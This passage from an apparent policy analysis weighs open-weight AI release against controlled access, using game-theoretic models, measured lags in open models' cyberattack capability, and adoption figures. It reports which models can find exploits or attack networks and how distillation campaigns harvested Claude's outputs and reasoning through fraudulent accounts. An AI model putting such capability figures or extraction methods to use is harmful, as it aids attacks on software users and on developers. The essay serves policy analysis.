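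The paper also lets players publish part of a model, and treats open weights as an example of partial release. With two players, partial release is never better than both full release and no release, because each equal increase in openness changes a player's payoff by the same amount. With more players, it can be the best choice. For example, a developer might open its model only up to the point where a competitor that learns a great deal from it becomes its closest rival. The game with partial release always has an equilibrium. In the all-or-nothing version with many players, finding out whether there is an equilibrium in which anyone publishes is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but this hardly matters for a game between two governments.

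The paper measures social welfare by total scientific progress. On that definition, every release raises welfare provided that the gains to the publisher and its competitors are positive, so welfare is highest when everyone publishes. This contradicts the paper's claim that, under certain conditions, an equilibrium with some closed models maximises welfare. Two of the corollaries also swap the gain a player gives its rivals with the gain it receives from them. The rule used above follows from the paper's basic definitions, so neither mistake affects it.

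### How quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* focuses on harm and leaves out the race. A laboratory already has a model useful for both attack and defence. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's benefits and losses, chooses how to release it.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can still steal them, train a copy on the model's outputs, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a comparable foreign release. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but a small hospital or a volunteer software maintainer has fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers have fewer still, and depend mostly on what is free and easy to use.

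Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate. The average wait in years is one divided by that rate. The rates for separate routes add up, so an attacker who could steal a model at a rate of 0.5 and find a foreign one at a rate of 0.5 would wait one year on average. In the paper's baseline, the rate is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

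At these rates, about 61% of sophisticated attackers and about 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year of withholding. Publishing at the start would therefore have given the model to the 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders who would otherwise still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release helps the slower group more, which here is the defenders.

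This result is easy to reverse. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers after a year. Even when attackers find substitutes faster, they gain more from release than defenders do if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, receive nearly the whole benefit of a release. Anyone who argues that withholding "only hurts defenders" has to show that these attackers would do little damage.

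### When release beats control

In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives how fast sophisticated attackers must be for open release to beat controlled access. Imagine first that they could never find a substitute. Controlled access would then be better than release by some margin. Divide that margin by all the harm these attackers would do if they had the model from the start, with later harm counting for less, and call the result θ (theta). If λ (lambda) is the attackers' substitution rate and ρ (rho) is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, release is better when

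λ > ρθ / (1 − θ).

The paper's baseline value of ρ is 0.35 a year. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is also 0.35 a year, so release is better than control when attackers can expect a substitute in less than about 2.9 years. The expected wait must be less than about 11 months if θ is 0.75, and less than about four months if θ is 0.9. The stronger the case for control would be without substitutes, the shorter the wait must be for release to be better.

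Some models have no threshold. When θ is 1 or more, opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are so large that control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers can find a substitute. When θ is zero or less, release is better even if those attackers never find one.

Commey also considers a hostile state that already has a substitute, perhaps because it built one. Withholding then takes nothing away from that state, so the choice depends on the other effects of release. Release is better if the yearly gain to defenders and ordinary users, minus the yearly harm from additional opportunistic misuse, is greater than the one-time loss from making the weights irretrievable, converted to a yearly figure by multiplying it by ρ. In the paper's baseline, additional opportunistic misuse causes 0.21 in harm a year, the loss from irretrievability is 0.13 a year, and other benefits are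 0.26 a year. Safeguarded open release is then better if it also saves defenders at least 0.08 a year in harm.

As is commonly argued, America gains nothing by keeping a model from the Chinese state if China can already match it. That doesn't settle whether thousands of less capable attackers should have the model too.

Unlike a substitute that China holds privately, one that a Chinese company publishes reaches sophisticated attackers, opportunists and defenders at the same time. Withholding American weights then no longer keeps the capability from opportunists, which strengthens the case for release, but defenders also need those weights less, which weakens the case. Commey's model cannot represent this properly because it assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Commey lists such common shocks among the cases the model excludes.

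### Whether defenders can finish in time

Between controlled access and immediate release lies a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets it later. The window protects people only if defenders finish deploying their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With μ (mu) as the defenders' deployment rate and τ (tau) as the length of the window in years, the chance of this is

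μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first fraction is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The rest is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, and the window lasts one year. Defenders therefore need two years on average and attackers three months, so the chance of success is only about 11%. Even an endless window would barely raise it, to 1/9. At the baseline rates of 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time.

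A short window is unlikely to succeed even at those favourable rates. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. An eleven-day window would have about a 7% chance of success, and that estimate is too high for Kimi K3 because the hosted model was not reserved for defenders.

The formula also shows how much a rival government's promise to wait could help defenders. Suppose that in the one-year example, expected releases from the rival country contribute 3 of the attackers' rate of 4. If the rival credibly agreed to wait, the rate would fall to 1, and the defenders' chance would rise from 11% to about 26%. Without any agreement, faster repairs that raised the deployment rate from 0.5 to 2.5 would increase the chance to about 38%.

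### Which policy wins under different assumptions

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm. He varies thirteen inputs over 2,048 settings and records which policy is best in each.

| Policy | Who gets the weights | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with removable safeguards | 43.6% of settings |
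| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, then everyone | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Nobody outside; users reach a hosted or gated model | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

Sophisticated attackers can strip out safeguards, but in the baseline safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. They also make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective, but the benefit outweighs this loss in most settings.

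The percentages count points in a grid whose limits Commey chose, and he warns that they are not probabilities. Controlled access is the best option in 7.7% of settings when he narrows those limits and in 32.3% when he widens them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The 43.6% is therefore not evidence that a particular model should be published.

How the results change with the assumptions is more informative. Going from the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to the highest raises the share for controlled access from 2.5% to 38.2%. Going from the slowest attackers to the fastest lowers it from 25.3% to 12.9%. Across these settings, the number of careless or casual attackers and the wider benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, both matter more than how quickly attackers can find a substitute. Public argument about open weights often focuses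 on whether China or some other determined adversary would get the capability anyway.

With every input at its baseline, the best policy in the model is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. This only narrowly beats immediate safeguarded release and is close to the model's two-year maximum, so Commey advises against reading the length as a recommendation.

### Why equal access favours the attacker

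*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the length of the window and models the contest within it week by week. A laboratory first announces how long defenders will have its new model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then race over the same undiscovered software flaws. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy first, knowing that the others will respond as well as they can.

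The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by taking the patch apart. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which generation of AI model it has. A working exploit does one unit of damage each week the attacker uses it, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch. The laboratory wants little damage but also incurs a penalty for every week of delay.

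Some of the inputs come from observation. The software industry takes about 63 days on average to repair known flaws, so the model has patches reach all users over nine weeks. The chances of success are much softer. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts with different specialities, gave them benchmark results, and averaged their estimates. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released publicly, to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected organisations, the estimates were:

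| Weekly chance of success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Writing an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Taking a patch apart | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Writing a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Testing a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a 0.25 weekly chance of success takes four weeks on average, so the table gives a rough timetable for a single flaw. When both sides use Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about 11.7 weeks to have an exploit ready and the defender about 13.2 to ship a patch. When both use Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7.1 weeks and the defender 10.2. Both sides are faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender finishes first, in 10.2 weeks compared with the attacker's 11.7.

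In the full game, the defender also gains much more from a lead over the attacker than from both sides improving together. When both sides move from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's loss falls only from 13.8 to 13.2 units. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.5 units.

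Commey reaches a compatible result by adding a delay between getting a model and using it effectively. With that delay, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers do. In Landolt and colleagues' game, defenders are unlikely to be faster because they must test patches and wait for them to be installed. If they could get patches tested and installed within days, the case for a window would be considerably weaker.

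### A head start of 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues find that the laboratory's best window for the step to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks with two flaws to repair and 12 weeks with one. Compared with immediate public release, the 24-week window lowers the loss by 3.5 units and the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. To test how far the result depends on GPT-5.1's estimates, they drew 150 sets of values from the range of those estimates. Some window was better than both immediate release and permanent withholding in 95% of the draws for this step, and in 80% to 87% for three earlier steps between models.

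That is decent support for having a window, but weak support for any particular length. Adding a single flaw doubles the window from 12 weeks to 24, and real software contains many flaws. The length also depends on the cost of delay, with a higher cost giving a shorter window. The paper sets this cost at one twentieth of the damage from a week of unhindered attack, without public data to support the estimate. The game also lets the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can do.

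Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, in which selected partners used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in their own software. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June 2026. Glasswing had begun in April, so the partners' head start lasted at most ten weeks, compared with 24 in the game. But Fable 5 is closed and came with safeguards against hacking, whereas the attacker in the game gets the new model's full abilities when the window ends. The game's "public release" is therefore closer to publishing weights than to what Anthropic did.

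The weakest assumption, for a world with two leading countries, is that the attacker stays a generation behind until the laboratory chooses to release its model. At Commey's baseline substitution rate of 0.95, a sophisticated attacker has a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, and at a rate of 4 the chance rises to 84%. An American laboratory could choose the ideal window and still lose most of the benefit of waiting because a Chinese company published a comparable model in the second month.

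### When the rival's release is a choice

None of the three papers models two governments that respond to each other's release policies and both suffer the resulting harm. The players in *Why Open Source?* respond to each other, but publication does harm only by helping a competitor. Commey includes foreign releases only as part of a fixed rate, not as decisions. Landolt and colleagues model a single laboratory and leave competition between laboratories to future work. The rivals in the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues share the harm, but their choices concern development, not release.

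Letting the rival's policy change the attackers' rate turns Commey's threshold into a simple game of this kind. If θ = 0.75, release is better once the rate exceeds 1.05. Suppose theft, copying and other routes give attackers a rate of 0.5, and a rival that publishes usually matches a new model within six months, adding about 2 to the rate. A government then prefers to withhold if its rival withholds, because 0.5 is below the threshold, and to publish if its rival publishes, because 2.5 is above it. If both governments are in this position, they are playing an assurance game, and both do better when both withhold.

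Whether the two governments need each other's restraint depends on the rival's speed. If the rival took three years to match a new model, its releases would add only about 0.33, the total of 0.83 would stay below the threshold, and the government would withhold whatever the rival did. If theft and copying alone gave attackers a rate above 1.05, the government would publish even if the rival promised never to. An agreement is useful between these two cases, and better security against theft would widen that range at its lower end.

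This version still includes only social benefits and harms. A government that also wants users and influence has another reason to publish while its rival withholds, and if that reason is strong enough, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

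## How far open models trail closed ones

Keeping a dangerous model closed delays public access to its abilities only until someone releases a comparable open-weight model. The benefit of one country holding back alone therefore depends on the capability lag, the time the best open-weight models take to match the abilities of the best closed models. In most 2026 tests of cyberattack skill, the lag was four to seven months.

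The lag can be long enough to prevent harm, not just postpone it. Suppose defenders with access to a closed model need five months to repair the flaws it can find. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, criminals have five months to exploit those flaws. If the developer withholds the weights and a rival publishes an equal model after four months, criminals have one month. If the rival takes six months, they have none. The 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated is about five and a half months, so the measured lag may or may not cover it.

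A lag this short also makes the rival's choice important. In Commey's terms, a rival's decision to release adds between 1.7 and 3 a year to the rate at which attackers find substitutes, enough on its own to pass the 1.05 threshold in the earlier example. A government in that position would withhold only if its rival did.

### Cyber tests of open and closed models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far an open model trails by finding the closed model it equals and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. Each model made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to eight that require ten years' experience in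 security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was behind the frontier even at release. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking. The larger gap fits an impression in the AI industry, reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, that open models can score well on narrow tests but still generalise less well than closed ones.

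In 2025 AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were older than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen. Open developers may not match those April models by August just because they matched February's in June. AISI's figure describes past lags, but a government deciding whether to withhold a new model needs a forecast of how soon open models will match it.

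### The evaluation of Kimi K3

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities above GLM-5.2's but well below those of the strongest closed models.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, which tests a multi-step network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 11 and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the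 whole attack once in ten attempts, so it can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network without human help once someone has given it initial access.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers switched off the American models' server-side safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full ability. The comparison therefore shows what each model can do, not how much help a criminal could get from its public version.

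A month earlier, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already closed the gap. The Kimi K3 results suggest that this claim was premature. But those results may already be out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three months later, did far better on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws.

### Other estimates of the lag

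The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a general index, keeps a separate index for cyber, and collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. yaroslavvb (2026) makes a similar calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately and named the American models it most resembled.

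| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on the cyber index | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber tests | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open models on the general index | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a general index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
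| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

These sources disagree even on whether open models are closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer in cyber, while Epoch estimated a longer lag in cyber than in general ability, though it measured the two lags months apart and on different models. A rule that let one country publish models up to the other's level would have to specify which ability to compare.

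The estimated gap also depends on how it is measured. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. It would average six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. AISI measures the gap on the day an open model comes out, when it is smallest. If the next strong open model takes three months to appear, a four-month gap grows to seven.

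Epoch warns that its general estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, as the last two rows of the table support, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their strongest models. Withholding such a model may delay public access by more than the measured lag, because the company could have published it before anyone else tested it.

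There is no clear trend in how far open models trail closed ones. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and July 2026, but Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew from an average of three months in the period before October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Epoch's October 2026 estimate for cyber is the most recent, but it was published a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released.

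### How a rival gets a substitute

A rival company can train a comparable model with its own researchers, data and chips. An American company cannot prevent that by keeping its weights private.

A rival could also steal the weights and have the model with no lag. A government that stole them would probably keep them for its own use, so the theft would not show up in comparisons of published models. Better security at the American companies would help against theft, but not against independent training.

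Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, does not require the other model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

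In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, a freely downloadable model gained some of Fable 5's ability within seven weeks of Fable 5 going on general sale.

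Some of the advisory's details are unreliable, however. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

How much distillation contributes to Chinese models is uncertain. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, points out that benchmark scores cannot separate gains from distillation from Chinese companies' own progress. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with its models to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax, yet AISI chose DeepSeek's V4-Pro as a candidate for the strongest open model at cyberattack. DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models, but its own research probably accounts for much of its success.

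### What Anthropic reported in October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gave early evidence that new protections had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The protections mainly cover Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before answering.

许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but not necessarily useless. Measuring how much the summaries taught the model would also require its score before distillation.

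OpenAI has also strengthened its protections. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic also accused Z.ai, which it calls by its older name, Zhipu, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Z.ai was developing GLM-5.3 at the time. Epoch's October estimate is based on that model, so without distillation the cyber lag might have been longer than six or seven months.

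### How hosted models may shorten the lag

American companies that keep their weights private may therefore be shortening the lag by selling access to their models, since rivals can train on any answer those models give. In the earlier example, where defenders need five months, cutting the lag from six months to four would give criminals a month to attack.

Preventing distillation is expensive. Anthropic says it gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying customers using trillions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process). It also warns that distillers can move to less protected models. This is another weakest-link problem, but it is among companies in one country, so the US government could address it without China's agreement.

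A company could offer its strongest model only to selected defenders, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos Preview. Distillers would then have far fewer outputs to collect, but the company would lose sales, and most defenders would have to work with weaker models.

If distillation matters a great deal, the new protections should eventually cause open models trained after autumn 2026 to fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon to test this, since Moonshot could have gathered its training data before the protections began. A longer lag would make American restraint more valuable even without a Chinese promise. If the lag stayed the same, Chinese developers would most likely be relying mainly on their own work or have found other models to copy.

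### Why equal scores do not mean equal danger

Models with similar scores on a general index can still differ widely in dangerous abilities. According to SCSP, Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch's general index and Claude Fable 5 scored 163, a gap of five points, compared with an average of eight in early 2026. Yet Kimi K3 could not produce the most serious kind of exploit for any of the flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest closed models did so for about half.

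Cyber tests are closer to the danger but still differ from real attacks. The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and has a route through the network deliberately built in. A model that completes it might fail against a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI did not adjust the open models for the best possible results, and a determined attacker might.

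A criminal may also get more help from a weaker open model that rarely refuses than from a stronger hosted model that refuses more often. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's strongest classes of model. This is consistent with the safeguards working, although Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. If they work, some criminals may already find open models more useful than the best closed ones.

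These cyber results don't show how far open models trail in other dangerous fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but that measures its safeguards, not whether its answers would help someone make a weapon.

### The cost of running large models

The hardware that the largest open models need is scarce even for their developers. Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

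Attackers can rent computing power, however, and open models are often cheap to use. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. Hardware requirements therefore limit who can run a large model privately more than who can afford to use one. A company that hosts an open model can still monitor its customers, but an attacker with enough hardware can run the model without one.

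In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. For casual attackers, this lag may matter more than the shorter lag of larger open models.

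## What publishing first gains in worldwide adoption

A country that withholds a model while its rival publishes a similar one loses users. Chinese companies now lead in downloads, but the leading country has changed twice since 2023, and one company accounts for most of China's present lead. Both facts weaken the claim, made by some advocates of open release, that lost users won't return because the first country to publish good models captures the world's developers.

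### Download shares by country

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that 41% of the models people download from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, even though China bans the site. This is the most widely quoted figure, and it comes from a report that Hugging Face (2026) published in March. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates the count to the year from February 2025 and gives the American share as 36.5%. Chinese models therefore had the largest share but not a majority, leading American ones by less than five points.

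Other researchers count differently. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models and excludes image generators and other kinds of model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) includes every kind of model with at least 200 downloads, but counts only one download per user per day. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* uses data from the same project and gives higher shares for popular new models.

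| Source | Period | China | United States | China's part of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 – August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 – February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| The Decoder | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 – March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 61% |

Longpre and colleagues report low shares because they credit 58% of downloads to individual users and online groups, many of whom repackage companies' models. Most of the disagreement between estimates disappears when only the two countries are compared, with China's share of their combined total between 52% and 61%.

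China's lead is larger in how developers use models than in how often they download them. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives (models made by retraining or adapting another) in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. They also found that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, the Chinese share of text processed by open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

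More recent figures cover companies rather than countries. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face put Google at 418 million for the year and Meta at 227 million. Alibaba's figure is its own, while the other two are Hugging Face's, and Alibaba counts generously. It claimed over 300,000 Qwen derivatives that month, when Hugging Face had found 151,448 (quoted by Constellation Research). Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 by the end of November (凤凰网, 2026, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月*).

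### Downloads and actual use

In Lambert and Brand's data, a download is any request for a model's files. A bank that copies a model once and runs it for years adds one download, while a testing program that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds. Longpre and colleagues mention a popular tool that still automatically downloads an old model that hardly anyone uses. Developers also try many models they never put into a product. In a survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

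OpenRouter comes closer to measuring use. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data, because its customers are not typical and its figures favour models that developers can't easily reach elsewhere. For instance, the figures don't include a company's use of Claude if it buys directly from Anthropic.

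Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80% of startups using open-source models use Chinese ones. People often misread this as 80% of all startups, and he later clarified what he meant. If a quarter of startups used open-source models, only a fifth of all startups would be using Chinese ones. The 80% figure is also one investor's estimate, not a survey result.

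Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and those above 100 billion for about 1%, according to Hugging Face figures reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A limit on dangerous capabilities would mainly affect the largest models, so a country could accept one and keep nearly all its downloads, but it would lose more in actual use. DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models carried up to 75.6% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in June 2025, although Qwen had far more downloads.

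China's lead in downloads also depends heavily on Alibaba. By March 2026 Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models and 723 million of American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American figure. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, that could therefore reduce China's share more than any action by the US government.

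### How adoption might become an advantage

Developers who choose a model family build software, tests and training methods around it, and other developers reuse that work. Rai describes this as self-reinforcing, since more users create more derivatives, which attract more users. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, not just after launches, so it seems that many developers choose it by habit. Switching also takes work, since a company that has retrained Qwen on its own documents would have to repeat the training on another model and check the results again.

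Alibaba can earn money from the adoption of its free Qwen model because it also sells cloud computing. It offers Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia, Africa and elsewhere, so the free model works as an advertisement for the paid service.

Smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less computing power to sell. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) say these companies release models openly partly for reputation, since doing so earns their researchers credibility abroad. By February 2026 DeepSeek had more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Competition at home is another motive, because once DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away strong models, it became harder to charge for a comparable closed one. Baidu, whose chief executive had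 been a prominent defender of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

Publication can also hold down a rival's prices. 凤凰网 reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in one test of web page design, at a listed price of $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) argues that such low prices have sped up worldwide adoption of Chinese models. An American company may have to cut its prices even if most of its customers stay. China could benefit this way without developers' loyalty, but only while its models remained good enough to be a real alternative.

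Influence on technical standards is harder to measure. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Among the latest papers from three leading AI conferences, three times as many used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. Familiarity with one country's models could make its file formats and methods standard, but neither figure shows that this has given Beijing any say over how people use AI.

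### Why publishers may not keep the gains

Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 came with licences that allow anyone to modify and redistribute them, which attracts developers but also lets other companies profit from the models. An American host can sell access to a Chinese model and keep the revenue. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in 2026, many of them tuned to run well on their own chips. A Chinese model that Nvidia has adapted helps to sell American hardware. Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether Chinese developers can turn adoption into lasting businesses.

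Many customers already divide their work among several models. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, describes the spread of "model routing", in which software sends hard tasks to an expensive model and simple ones to a cheap model. In June 2026 open models handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform for building web services. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models. A company with routing software can often switch models by changing a setting, unless it has retrained the old model or relies on behavior specific to it.

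### Whether early leads last

Both earlier leaders lost their positions quickly. The French company Mistral supplied the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, but by February 2026 the share for all of Europe was 4%. Meta's Llama models led next, peaking at 44% in August 2024. Their share then halved about every nine months, reaching 11% eighteen months later. In Lambert and Brand's data, Llama fell from 37.4% of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025 to none by August. Some use probably continued, because the data cover only the ten most used open models each month.

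Developers seem to have chosen models based on quality. In users' blind votes on the website Arena, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads about eight months later. Meta published well before Alibaba became dominant and had the larger following, but these advantages didn't preserve its lead once its models fell behind.

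Llama kept part of its following. In February 2026 it still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives, despite few new releases. That May, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 remained the most downloaded in its size class. Some of those downloads will have come from automated programs, but the derivatives suggest that real users stayed.

Attention to individual models fades even faster. Hugging Face puts average engagement with an open model at about six weeks. Developers mostly don't stay with the first model they adopt, so a short head start secures only part of the adoption gain, and a rival that matches a release within a few months can still win over many developers.

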